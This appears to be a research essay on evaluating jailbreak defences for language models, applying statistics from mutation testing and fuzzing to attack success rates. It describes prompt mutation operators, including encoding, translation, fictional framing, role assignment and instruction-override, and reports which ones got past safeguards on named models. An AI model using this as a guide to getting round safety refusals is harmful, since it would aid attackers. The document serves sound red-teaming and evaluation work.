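Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts independently from a generator and the model fails on none of them. The observed ASR is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.3%. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is therefore about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would include at least one failure. For other sample sizes with no failures, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of draws.

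The bound applies to a single prompt from that generator. If the failure rate is 0.3%, another 1,000 prompts have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. So even after 1,000 prompts without a failure, the next person to run the same tool for the same time could still have a high chance of finding a jailbreak.

A model can also have a low attack success rate but fail every time on a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 belongs to a family that always works, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of them, even though an attacker who used only that family would always succeed.

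The calculation assumes that the draws are independent, and mutated prompts often aren't. LEST's 1,836 prompts came from 87 seeds. If none had succeeded, the bound would have been 0.16%, assuming independent prompts. In the extreme case, where all the prompts from a seed succeed or fail together, the test would amount to 87 draws and the bound would be 3.4%. Near-duplicates also make a sample look larger than it is.

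The judge matters here too. If it misses 20% of real failures, the bound for 1,000 draws rises from 0.3% to about 0.37%.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

When a test does find failures, the developer will probably try to fix them. The question is then how likely the generator is to produce a failure of a kind that nobody has seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate for problems of this form while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of draws:

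chance that the next draw is a new kind ≈ f₁ ÷ n

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* demonstrates the Good-Turing estimate with a simulation of the original problem. Each message has a three-letter key, and some keys are much more common than others. Among 2,000 messages, 802 keys appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new key was 802 ÷ 2,000, or 40.1%. Of another 1,000 messages, 41.2% had a key not seen in the first 2,000.

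This works because each message in the sample can be treated as a new one and compared with the other 1,999. It counts as a discovery if none of them has its key, which is true only of messages whose key occurs once in the sample. The share of such messages therefore estimates how often a new message brings a new key.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the idea to fuzzing, treating each path through a program's code as a species and each input as a specimen of the path it takes. In one example, the fuzzer AFL ran for 12 hours on a program that reads images. It generated 63.6 million inputs without causing a crash, and 447 paths had been taken by exactly one input. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 ÷ 63.6 million, or about 1 in 142,000. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 1 in 1.3 million.

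Those figures also put an upper bound on the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input reveals an undiscovered fault. If an input that crashes counts as a different species from one that takes the same path safely, the first crash must belong to a new species, since nothing has crashed so far. The chance of a crash therefore can't be higher than the chance of finding a new species, many of which will be harmless.

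With jailbreaks, a tester could count kinds of failure. Suppose 10,000 independently drawn prompts produce 140 failures of 12 kinds, and 5 of the kinds appear once. The ASR is 1.4%, but the chance that the next prompt produces a new kind of failure is only about 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. If the developer fixed all 12 kinds without affecting anything else, roughly 0.05% of prompts from this generator would still succeed.

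The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind. It is 1.4%, the same as the ASR, if each of the 140 failures is its own kind (f₁ = 140), and 0% if they are all one kind (f₁ = 0). Software fuzzers can classify every input, including those that cause no failure, by its path through the code. Language models have no such ready-made classification, so Yu and colleagues had to do without code coverage in GPTFuzzer. A tester might sort failures by goal, original template or the tactic in the prompt, and each choice could give a different estimate.

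Good-Turing is also little help after a run with no failures, unless the tester can classify the refusals. With no failures, f₁ is zero, so the estimate implies that failure is impossible. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) replace zero counts in fuzzing with one, which would give an estimate of 0.1% for 1,000 prompts. This is lower than the 0.3% bound because it doesn't account for the possibility that the tester was lucky.

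### Searches that learn from success

Good-Turing and the zero-failure bound both assume that the chance of drawing each kind of prompt stays the same throughout the test. A generator can produce some kinds more often than others, as long as those probabilities don't change. GPTFuzzer and most of its successors break this assumption because they save successful prompts and mutate them further.

AFL does this too, and Böhme's example shows the consequences. Nearly six hours into the run, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. AFL then found an input that opened up a new part of the program, and the total rose sharply, reaching 5,392 after a week. In tests on six programs, Böhme found that such errors shrank as the runs went on, because a fuzzer changes its behaviour less often when it rarely finds anything new.

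Three years later, however, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for fuzzers that learn from code coverage. An engineer who stopped when the estimate fell below an acceptable level might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to actually reach that level. The chance of finding a particular fault rises during the run, because the fuzzer saves inputs that are closer to it. An estimate that averages over the whole run includes the early period, when the fault was harder to reach.

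Attempts to correct for this have had mixed results. Lee and Böhme tested several estimators on eight programs. One counts rare events only since the fuzzer last saved an input, and its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Another keeps separate counts for each saved input, and its estimates were usually too high, typically by a factor of between 10 and 100. Overestimates waste testing time, but underestimates could lead a developer to release an unsafe system. When the fuzzer did not adapt, Good-Turing mostly overestimated.

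Adaptive jailbreak generators probably have a larger bias, because they reward successful attacks directly. Suppose such a tool makes 1,000 prompts that all fail, then finds one that works and makes variations of it that succeed 30% of the time. The 0.3% bound from the first 1,000 prompts was correct for the tool before its first success, but it doesn't apply afterwards.

The overall ASR from such a run has no clear meaning either, since it mixes early prompts with later ones that build on the early successes. One solution is to treat the whole run as a single attack and estimate the chance that a new run with a given query budget succeeds. The tester can do this by restarting the tool from scratch many times, but this takes a lot of queries. If 20 independent runs of 1,000 queries each all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a new run succeeds is still 14%.

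### Prompts the generator cannot produce

In a footnote to his example, Böhme restricts all the statistical claims to inputs that AFL can make from its seeds and mutation operators. He compares this to collecting insects with a net, which misses any species smaller than the mesh. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) likewise write in *Reachable Coverage* that "a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code that is unreachable."

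*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same limit in terms of attackers. A security assessor can use Good-Turing to estimate the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, provided that the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. For mutated prompts, the equivalent attacker would run the same generator for no longer than the tester did, so the estimate doesn't cover someone who uses a new attack.

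Researchers disagree about whether mutation testing, which plants faults in the program and doesn't rely on sampling inputs, avoids this problem. Gopinath and colleagues argue that it gives the best available estimate of the defects that remain after testing. Suppose a program has a small undiscovered bug, and one of the mutants happens to correct it. A test that told this mutant apart from the program would have exposed the bug, so the mutant must survive as long as the bug is undiscovered. They conclude that the number of surviving mutants can be used to rank programs by how many defects remain. Böhme maintains that a set of passing tests gives no degree of confidence in a program's correctness, even if it kills every mutant that tests could kill.

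The disagreement is partly about what to estimate. Gopinath and colleagues want to rank programs by their remaining defects, while Böhme wants to estimate the probability that further testing would reveal one. But Gopinath and colleagues' argument also depends on the mutation operators, since it holds only for bugs that some mutant would correct. In any case, the argument concerns changes to the program, so it doesn't support the same conclusion about a block rate on mutated prompts.

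A better statistic would not remove the restriction. If two models respond with the same probabilities to every prompt the generator can make, no test that uses only this generator can distinguish them, even if one refuses every other harmful prompt and the other always complies. Distinguishing them requires either prompts from another source or a reason to believe that a model's behaviour on the generator's prompts carries over to other prompts. The coupling effect is a hypothesis in software testing that would provide a reason of this kind.

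## Which mutated prompts should not count?

A block rate can support a claim about new attacks only if it fairly summarises the attacks already tried. Some mutated prompts distort it, because mutation operators make some harmful requests harmless, garble others, and produce many prompts that differ by only a word or two. Mutation testers have the same problem with programs and have measured how much it matters.

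### Equivalent mutants

Equivalent mutants, such as M4 in the `min` example, unfairly lower a test suite's score unless the tester leaves them out. Suppose a tool makes 100 mutants, of which 7 are equivalent. A suite that kills 90 has a raw score of 90%, but its true score is 90 ÷ 93, or about 97%. The tester has to find the 7 equivalent mutants to make this correction.

No tool can find every equivalent mutant, because the problem is undecidable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program silently runs some code and then prints 1, and a mutant of it prints 2 instead. The two print different numbers if the code stops, but neither prints anything if it runs forever, so the mutant is equivalent only when the code never stops. A tool that recognised every equivalent mutant could therefore also determine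 whether any piece of code stops.

People can tell whether most mutants are equivalent, but slowly. Schuler and Zeller (2013), in *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants*, examined by hand 20 undetected mutants from each of seven Java programs. They found that 63 of the 140 (45%) were equivalent. Classifying a mutant took 14 minutes and 28 seconds on average, and the hardest took 130 minutes.

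Equivalent mutants made up only 7.39% of all the mutants in that study, including those the tests had caught. They were much more common among the undetected mutants because tests can catch other mutants but not equivalent ones. Schuler and Zeller point out that this problem gets worse as the test suite improves. In the example with 7 equivalent mutants, if the suite kills 80 mutants, 7 of the 20 survivors are equivalent, and if it kills 93, all 7 survivors are.

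The rate also varies between programs. In *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) found that 215 of 1,992 mutants (11%) from seven Java projects were equivalent, but the median rate per project was only 2.97%.

A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, can find some equivalent mutants with little computation. In *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, Papadakis, Jia and colleagues (2015) compiled 129,161 mutants of six large C programs and compared their machine code with that of the originals. The machine code was identical for 9,551 mutants (7.4%), so a tester could safely discard them. The method misses equivalent mutants whose machine code differs. On 18 programs where people had already identified 990 equivalent mutants, it found about 30% of them.

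Meta has used a language model for the same job. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, gave Llama 3.1 70B two versions of a piece of code and asked whether both would always do the same thing. They checked its answers by hand on 381 mutants. Of the mutants it rejected as equivalent, 79% really were (its precision), and it found 47% of the equivalent mutants (its recall).

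Many of the detector's mistakes occurred when the model that wrote the mutants had left the code unchanged and only added a comment announcing a bug. The detector tended to treat the comment as accurate. After a simple program stripped out added comments and discarded exact copies, precision rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.96. Foster and colleagues attribute this result to easy mutants rather than to any great skill at judging equivalence, since a person had to think noticeably longer about only 10 of the 381.

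### Duplicate and subsumed mutants

Two mutants can also be equivalent to each other but not to the original. Papadakis and colleagues found that 27,163 of their mutants, or 21%, duplicated another one. Duplicates can raise or lower the score, because a test suite kills either all copies of a mutant or none.

A *subsumed* mutant is redundant in a less obvious way, because every test that kills a particular other mutant also kills it. In the `min` example, M1 always returns a, so a test kills it only when a is greater than b. M3 returns the larger number instead of the smaller, so any test with two different numbers kills it. Every test that kills M1 therefore kills M3 as well, so M3 is redundant. With the single test (2, 1), the score is 2 out of 3 (67%) if M3 is counted and 1 out of 2 (50%) if it isn't.

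Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing the Validity of Selective Mutation with Dominator Mutants*, measured how much this kind of redundancy inflates scores. They made an average of about 4,850 mutants per program from seven small C programs. For each program, they found a small set of mutants, 41 on average, such that any tests that killed the set would also kill every other mutant that the full collection of tests could kill. Test suites that killed every mutant from a standard, smaller set of operators scored above 90% on all the killable mutants, but only 63% to 79% on these small sets.

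*Less is more*, from the makers of the Java mutation testing tool Pitest, warns that enabling more mutation operators can raise the score without giving more reason to trust the tests. The same can happen with prompts. If a model refuses a seed prompt, an operator that swaps one word for a synonym can produce hundreds of variants that the model also refuses.

### Prompts that have become harmless or garbled

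If we read a block rate as a mutation score, a harmless request corresponds to the original program, so a mutated prompt that has lost its harmful intent corresponds to an equivalent mutant. For example, deleting "stolen" from a question about selling a stolen bicycle leaves an ordinary question about selling a bicycle.

Equivalent mutants can only lower a mutation score, but a harmless prompt can distort a block rate in either direction, because a defence may refuse it anyway. Near copies can also cause errors in both directions:

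| Prompt | What happens | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | The model refuses it | Block rate too high |
| Harmless | The model answers, and the judge sees that the answer is harmless | Block rate too high |
| Harmless | The model answers, and the judge mistakes the answer for a harmful one | ASR too high |
| Garbled | The model can't follow it and gives no useful answer | Block rate too high |
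| Near copy of a blocked prompt | The model blocks it too | Block rate too high |
| Near copy of a successful prompt | It succeeds too | ASR too high |

The second row is easy to overlook because the model and the judge both behaved correctly. The tester's error is to record a blocked attack where there was no attack, and a formula that corrects for the judge's errors would not remove it.

LEST, the tool that Moshood and colleagues built, applies four checks to each new prompt before adding it to the pool:

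| Check | LEST rejects a prompt if |
|---|---|
| Grammar | A language model trained on judgements of grammaticality scores it below 0.5 |
| Naturalness | GPT-2, an early language model, finds its wording more than twice as surprising as the seed's |
| Meaning | Its similarity in meaning to the seed, as another model measures it, is below 0.80 |
| Difference | Its characters match those of its parent or seed too closely, with a similarity above 0.95 |

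The first two checks are meant to remove garbled prompts, the third removes those that have drifted from the original request, and the fourth removes near copies. Moshood and colleagues give totals for the later selection rather than for each check. That selection also raised the threshold for similarity in meaning to 0.85. Its final filter, a safety classifier, removed 13 prompts that it didn't label as harmful.

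Three researchers then read a sample of 150 remaining prompts. They judged 134 (89%) to have kept the harmful intent of the seed, but only 99 (66%) met their standard for being understandable. The checks on grammar and naturalness had evidently missed a lot of awkward text.

Checking meaning automatically is difficult because a small change in wording can make a harmful prompt harmless. LEST converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the embeddings. *D-Judge* (2026) tested this kind of comparison on 100 rewritten responses. People had judged whether each rewrite gave the same amount of usable information as the original. Embeddings agreed with those judgements less well than a check of whether the original and the rewrite implied each other. The same may be true for prompts, which the experiment didn't test.

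A classifier that removes "harmless" prompts may also discard the best-disguised attacks, because jailbreaks often work by making a harmful request look innocent. Moshood and colleagues saw a related problem when their classifier labelled some harmful prompts about bias as harmless, and they didn't use it on that category. The error would be worse if the classifier and the defence missed the same attacks, because the classifier would then remove the prompts that the defence fails to stop.

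Text that baffles a person may still work on a model, so a garbled prompt that gets a useful answer to the original question is a successful attack and should count. If the reply shows that the model didn't understand the prompt, the prompt tested the model's reading ability more than its safeguards.

### Why the apparent jailbreaks are the least reliable

Of the sampled prompts, 89% kept their harmful intent, but the share was far lower among the prompts that seemed to work. Human readers decided that the mutated prompt had lost the harmful intent in 159 (51%) of the 312 cases that the automated judges flagged. They were confident that the intent remained in only 88 (28%).

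A model that refuses most harmful requests will answer harmless ones much more often, so harmless prompts make up a larger share of the apparent jailbreaks than of all the prompts tried. That share is likely to grow as the defence improves. Schuler and Zeller found the same pattern in software testing, where equivalent mutants, which are code changes that don't affect a program's behaviour, made up 7% of all mutants but 45% of the undetected ones. So a tester who finds that 89% of a random sample of prompts are valid can't assume that 89% of the reported jailbreaks are valid too.

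False alarms can also make one operator look more dangerous than another. In LEST, the operator that swaps one social group for another produced 100 of the apparent failures, more than any other, but human readers confirmed only 3. Paraphrasing produced 95, and the readers confirmed 8. The group-swapping operator was exempt from the check that mutations preserve meaning, because changing the group is supposed to change the meaning. Moshood and colleagues consider 19 confirmed failures too few to rank the operators.

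Reading the apparent failures corrects the number of successful attacks but not the total number of prompts. For Claude Opus 4.8, it reduced the ASR from 7.0% to 0.44%, but the total of 1,798 still includes harmless prompts that the model refused. If about 11% of the prompts had lost their intent, as in the sample of 150, the correct total is closer to 1,600 and the ASR is about 0.5%. The change is small here, but it would be much larger for a tool with looser checks. A tester who removes harmless prompts only from the apparent failures will always make the defence look safer than it is. Checking a random sample of the refused prompts as well would avoid this.

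### Answers that give the attacker nothing

A prompt can keep its harmful intent and still get an answer that only looks like compliance. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses into five types: refusals, answers to a different question, answers too vague to use, wrong answers, and real successes. In its analysis, widely used GPT-4-based judges overestimated the attack success rate by 27% on average. The paper suggests that elaborate attacks are part of the cause, since disguising a request can distort its meaning and lead the model to answer a different question.

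Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, had this problem when they tried to break a defence built by the AI company Anthropic. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), most of their reports involved rewording harmful questions in milder or vaguer terms. Automated graders often gave the answers high scores because they contained the expected key words, but many answers lacked the steps or context needed to act on them. Many mutation operators also swap words for milder ones, so their apparent successes may also be answers too incomplete to use.

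It is hard to check whether dangerous instructions would work, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers. They trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics and biology, then attacked them with eight kinds of jailbreak. All eight got past the refusals in mathematics, but the answers were often wrong, with accuracy falling by as much as 92%.

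In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) checked the individual steps of responses against web sources. On three of four public benchmarks, they reclassified between 22% and 51% of the sampled "successful" jailbreaks as invalid. They also collected 154 responses from models that had chosen to give a false answer that looked harmful. Five other judging methods counted between 57% and 96% of these as successful jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues' own method still counted 42%, although they hadn't confirmed that every response contained an error.

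Whether a useless answer counts as a failure of the defence depends on the claim being tested. Wu and colleagues note that answering a harmful request can break a developer's policy even if the answer is wrong. Such an answer matters less to someone who wants to know how much real help an attacker can get. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) scores each response separately for how far it endorses the harmful aim and for how much practical help it provides. A response that condemns the aim and then explains how to achieve it would do well on the first score and badly on the second.

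If a harmful prompt gets a useless answer and the tester cares about practical help, the prompt stays in the total and counts as blocked, because it was a real attack that failed. A harmless prompt should be removed from the total because it was not an attack.

### Cleaning a set of 100 prompts

Suppose a tool makes 100 mutated prompts. Sixty are near copies of one prompt that the model blocks, and it blocks all 60. Another 10 have become harmless, and the model blocks them too. The remaining 30 are distinct and harmful, and 6 of them get through. The raw block rate is 94%.

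Removing the 10 harmless prompts leaves 84 blocked out of 90, or 93%. Counting the 60 near copies as one prompt then leaves 31 prompts, of which the model blocked 25, for a cleaned block rate of 81%. Together, the two changes raise the ASR from 6% to 19%, and in this example almost all of the increase comes from counting the near copies as one.

Small changes to the example alter the size and direction of the error:

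| 60 near copies | 10 harmless prompts | Raw block rate | Cleaned block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Refused | 94% | 81% |
| Blocked | Answered and misjudged as jailbreaks | 84% | 81% |
| Successful | Refused | 34% | 77% |

In the second case, the raw figure is nearly right, but only because two errors happen to cancel. In the third, it makes a fairly strong defence look very weak. An adaptive generator could easily produce a result like this, since it makes many variations of whatever has already worked.

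The cleaned rate of 81% is a better guide to how many *different* attacks the model stopped. If a tester instead wants to know what share of this tool's output the model blocks, the count should include the copies and leave out only the harmless prompts.

Deciding which prompts are copies is harder than it looks in the example. Moshood and colleagues required each pair of prompts from the same seed to differ in at least 40% of their combined vocabulary. A threshold of 20% would have kept 11,081 prompts, and a threshold of 60% would have kept only 205. Thresholds that look reasonable can therefore give counts of distinct prompts that differ more than fiftyfold.

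Two prompts that differ by a word can also get opposite responses, whereas duplicate programs always pass and fail the same tests. Even the same prompt can get different responses on different tries. When Moshood and colleagues sent the apparently successful prompts to the models four more times, their automated judges rated about 80% of the responses as compliant. If 1 of the 60 near copies had succeeded, a tester could record the group as 59/60 blocked, which leaves the cleaned block rate at about 81%, or as a successful attack, which lowers it to 77%. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, which is a reason to record the group as a successful attack.

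Conversely, prompts with very different wording may be redundant. To find redundant program mutants, Kurtz and colleagues compared which tests killed each mutant and ignored how similar the code was. A tester could do the same for prompts by sending them all to many different defences. If every defence that blocks prompt A also blocks prompt B, then B adds little to a test that already includes A. A tester with only one model can't make this comparison, because the only result for each prompt is whether that one defence blocked it.

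### Where the analogy with programs fails

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and a single input that produces different outputs proves they are not. The question has a correct answer, even though people sometimes get it wrong. In a 1980 experiment that Papadakis and colleagues describe, testers classified only about 80% of mutants correctly.

Whether a mutated prompt has kept its harmful intent is a matter of judgement. One reader may consider a vaguer version of a dangerous question harmful, while another considers it educational. Moshood and colleagues measured agreement among their three readers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.63 for whether the 150 sampled prompts had kept their intent and 0.56 for the judgements on the 312 apparent failures.

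These disagreements affect the results. Among the 312 cases, the readers found the intent of 47 prompts unclear and could not agree on another 18. They then assessed the responses to the 135 prompts whose intent was harmful or unclear. They judged 19 responses compliant and 94 non-compliant, and left 22 undecided. Moshood and colleagues count only the 19, but a tester who also counted the undecided ones as failures would report 41, more than twice as many, from the same responses.

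## Does stopping simple mutations imply stopping their combinations?

A tester with twelve mutation operators can apply each one to a harmful request and get twelve prompts. Applying two different operators in sequence gives another 132, and applying three gives 1,320 more. If a defence that blocks the twelve simple versions would also block nearly all the combinations, the tester could make a claim about the combinations without testing them. Software testers reason this way about faults in programs, and they have good evidence for it.

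### The coupling effect and the competent programmer

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed the coupling effect in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). It holds that tests that can tell a correct program from every version with one simple error will also expose more complex errors. Offutt later made this more precise, as Jia and Harman explain in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (2011). He defined a simple fault as a single change to the program's text and a complex fault as more than one. His *coupling effect hypothesis* is that tests that detect all the simple faults in a program will detect a high percentage of the complex ones. His *mutation coupling effect hypothesis* makes the same prediction for mutants.

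The prediction about mutants is much easier to check, because a tool can make as many higher-order mutants as a researcher wants. Whether mutants resemble programmers' real mistakes is a separate question.

The *competent programmer hypothesis*, which dates from the same year, says that programmers write programs that are close to correct ones. It is related to the later finite neighbourhood hypothesis. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) explains how it works together with the coupling effect. If a competent programmer wrote a program P that passes all its tests, then either P is correct or some other program in Φ, the set of programs close to P, is. The tester then ensures that the tests kill P's simple mutants, which are a small part of Φ. If the coupling effect holds, the same tests rule out every other program in Φ that behaves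 differently from P, so P must be correct.

Budd and colleagues proved that the coupling effect holds for some very simple kinds of program. One is the decision table, a list of rules that each match a pattern of yes-or-no conditions and trigger certain actions. Where a rule ignores a condition, a mutant makes the rule require a yes or a no. Any tests that use every rule and kill every non-equivalent mutant will also expose every other table with the same conditions and actions that behaves differently. A table with 20 conditions and 10 rules has at most 400 mutants, so 400 tests are enough, even though the table has more than a million possible inputs.

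The proof requires each rule to trigger a different set of actions, so that you can tell from the output which rule applied. Without that requirement, Budd and colleagues found two tables that behaved differently but gave the same results on a set of tests that killed all the mutants. You can seldom tell from a model's refusal what triggered it, so this proof has no obvious counterpart for jailbreaks.

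### Experiments with more than one fault

For ordinary programs, the evidence is experimental. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward selected more than 22,000 higher-order mutants, and their tests killed all of them. If those mutants were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of such mutants that would survive is about 0.014%.

Offutt tried every second-order mutant of some small programs. Bybro (2003), in *A Mutation Testing Tool for Java Programs*, gives Offutt's figures for a program that classifies triangles. It had 951 first-order mutants and 350,982 second-order mutants. Offutt built a test suite that killed all the first-order mutants, and it also killed all but ten of the second-order ones. According to Jia and Harman, his suites killed more than 99% of the second-order and third-order mutants overall.

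These suites had perfect scores on the simple mutants, but few suites do in practice. *The Theory of Composite Faults* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2017) therefore proposes a version of the coupling effect that doesn't depend on a perfect score. This *composite fault hypothesis* is that a test that detects a fault when it is the only one in the program will very probably still detect it when there are others.

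They checked this with past changes to 25 Apache Commons Java libraries. They undid each change in the library's current version and kept as faults the reversals that made at least one test fail. They then combined these faults at random into 1,126 pairs. About 99.9% of the tests that had detected a fault alone also detected the pair. In the mathematics library, they combined up to 64 faults at once, and the figure was still 99.0%. On average, the faults in a group of 64 made 220 tests fail when tested separately, and combining them hid three of those failures and produced about two new ones.

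One small library was a clear exception. On average, its faults made 4.8 tests fail when separate but only 1.6 when combined. A program whose faults often mask each other can therefore go unnoticed in the overall figure.

### Why combined faults seldom hide each other

Suppose a program should add 2 to a number and then multiply the result by 3. One faulty version adds 4 instead of 2, another multiplies by 2 instead of 3, and a third makes both mistakes.

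| Version | Result for input 2 | Result for input 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: (x + 2) × 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Adds 4 | 18 | 27 |
| Multiplies by 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Adds 4 and multiplies by 2 | **12** | 18 |

A test with input 2 detects each mistake alone but misses the combination, because the errors happen to cancel. Testers call this *fault masking*. A test with input 5 detects all three faulty versions.

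Masking is rare because the later step must turn a wrong intermediate value into exactly the right answer. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce calculate how often this would happen by chance. Suppose the later step takes one of m possible values and returns one of n possible outputs. There are n^m functions of this kind. If the wrong intermediate value has to give the right answer, that fixes one of the m outputs and leaves n^(m−1) functions. The chance of masking is therefore

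n^(m−1) ÷ n^m = 1/n

and the test detects the combination with probability 1 − 1/n. For a step that returns a whole number from 0 to 255, this is 99.6%. For a step that returns only yes or no, it is 50%.

Wah had earlier reached a similar result under stricter assumptions. A test that detects each fault separately misses the combination about 1/n of the time, and two such tests both miss it about 1/n² of the time. Wah also predicted that coupling would become unreliable in programs with very many steps. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce disagree, because in their model the rate of masking stays the same no matter how many steps are faulty.

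These calculations treat every wrong function as equally likely, whereas a real bug usually leaves most of the code intact. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce argue that this shouldn't make masking much more common, but they can't assign probabilities to the different cases and rely on their experiment instead.

The theory also applies only when the faults lie in separate steps. Two changes that affect the same step can create a new fault that behaves differently from either change alone. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce call this *strong interaction* and exclude it from their calculation. They measured it roughly by counting tests that failed only on the combined faults. Such failures were about as rare as masking.

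Prompts don't fit the theory well on either count. A defence either blocks a prompt or lets it through, so it is more likely to succeed by accident than if there were many possible wrong answers. Two mutation operators also usually rewrite the same text, so they are more likely to interact strongly. For example, translating a request changes the words that a second operator rewrites, and the model responds to the final text as a whole.

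### Combined mutants that are harder to kill

Jia and Harman wanted mutants that imitate subtle faults, so they looked for exceptions to the coupling effect, in particular *strongly subsuming* higher-order mutants. Every test that kills such a mutant also kills each of its parts, but some tests that kill the parts don't kill the combination. The arithmetic program above is a mild example if its inputs can't be negative, because every input then exposes each mistake alone, but every input except 2 exposes the two together.

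These mutants seem to be rare. Only 2 of the 1,126 pairs of faults from the Apache libraries met the definition, so a researcher who wants them has to search through many ordinary combinations.

Two program changes that are said to mask each other do not always cancel out. *Do Mutations of Strongly Subsuming Second-Order Mutants Really Mask Each Other?* (Diniz, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reports that in almost half of these mutants, which each combine two changes, the program does not reach one change when the other is present. Prompt operators can interfere in a similar way. If the second operator erases the effect of the first, the resulting prompt is a simple mutation even though two operators were applied.

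### Combining twelve jailbreak operators

Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, tested combinations of twelve prompt operators, including translation, rewording, encoding, fictional framing and giving the model a role. A language model applied the operators to 520 plainly harmful requests, first one at a time and then in all 132 ordered pairs of different operators. The order matters because encoding a translated request may give a different result from translating an encoded one.

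Bugnot and colleagues reported the results in May 2026 for DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They chose these models, which were already old, because stricter safeguards might have blocked all the weak attacks and hidden any differences between combinations. They counted a response as a success only if automated judges found it both unsafe and responsive to the original request.

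Most operators did badly alone. The exception was fictional framing:

| Average share of the 520 requests that succeeded | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| The other eleven operators | 7.3% | 9.8% | 3.4% |

Bugnot and colleagues used a classifier for each operator to check whether both alterations were recognisable in the final prompt. For each model, they dropped the pairs in which both alterations survived less often than in the median pair, which for DeepSeek meant fewer than 134 of the 520 prompts. A remaining pair counted as a successful combination if its success rate on prompts where both alterations survived was higher than that of each operator alone.

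Depending on the model, between 5% and 14% of the 132 pairs passed (roughly 7 to 18 pairs). No pair passed on all three models.

Many combinations failed because one alteration destroyed the other. When an operator that disguised individual characters came first, usually either the next operator removed all recognisable trace of the disguise or the disguise spoiled the next alteration. Other combinations kept both alterations but gained nothing. For example, Bugnot and colleagues paired an operator meant to override the model's instructions with character disguise, translation, encoding or rewording. Both alterations survived in an average of 338 prompts per pair, but only 0.76% of those prompts succeeded.

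Adding fictional framing after a weak operator raised the success rate well above the weak operator's, but the combination generally did worse than fictional framing alone. One of the paper's tables marks such a pair as a gain on all three models, apparently because the comparison is only with the weaker operator.

The figure of 5% to 14% depends partly on how Bugnot and colleagues counted. They dropped about half of the 132 pairs before comparing success rates but still divided by all 132, so the share that passed was about twice as high among the pairs they compared. They also counted any improvement over the single operators, so some of the gains may be due to chance. If a pair succeeds on 10% of 134 prompts, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points.

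The comparison may also be biased because the rate for a pair covers only the prompts in which both alterations survived, while the rate for a single operator covers all 520. If both alterations tend to survive in requests that the model is more willing to answer anyway, the pair will look more effective than it is. The bias could also run the other way. The classifiers that checked for survival add some noise, since they were about 92% accurate on a human-labelled sample.

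Bugnot and colleagues conclude that the models were broadly resilient to simple two-step combinations. They stopped at two steps because longer sequences required too many resources to test, and they didn't search for the best combinations or use the models' responses to choose the next step. An attacker could try longer sequences, search for the best ones and adapt to the responses, so they intended the experiment as a lower bound on what combinations can do.

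### What a coupling rate for prompts would measure

The experiment compares average success rates, so it doesn't yet show whether the coupling effect holds for prompts. The coupling effect is about combinations whose parts the tests have already caught, so testing it for prompts means measuring how often a combination succeeds on a goal for which the defence blocked each part alone.

Take two operators, A and B, and the goals for which the defence blocked both the prompt made with A and the prompt made with B. The *conditional coupling rate* is the share of those goals for which it also blocks the combination:

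coupling rate = goals on which A, B and the combination were all blocked ÷ goals on which A and B were both blocked

The remaining goals are *breakthroughs*, where the combination succeeded although neither part had alone. The rate resembles Gopinath, Jensen and Groce's measure for programs, which also starts with faults that the tests detected separately.

Suppose we test three models on 100 harmful goals. On each model, mutation A alone succeeds on 20 goals and mutation B alone succeeds on a different 20, so the model blocks both on the remaining 60.

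| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes with A alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Successes with B alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Successes with the combination | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Breakthroughs among the 60 goals | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Conditional coupling rate | 100% | 67% | 100% |

On model X, the combination succeeds on the same goals as A, so an attacker who tries A, B and the combination would succeed on 40 goals. On model Y, the combination succeeds on 20 goals where both A and B failed, so the same attacker would succeed on 60. Average success rates don't distinguish the two models, because the combination's rate is 20% on both, no higher than the rate for A or B alone.

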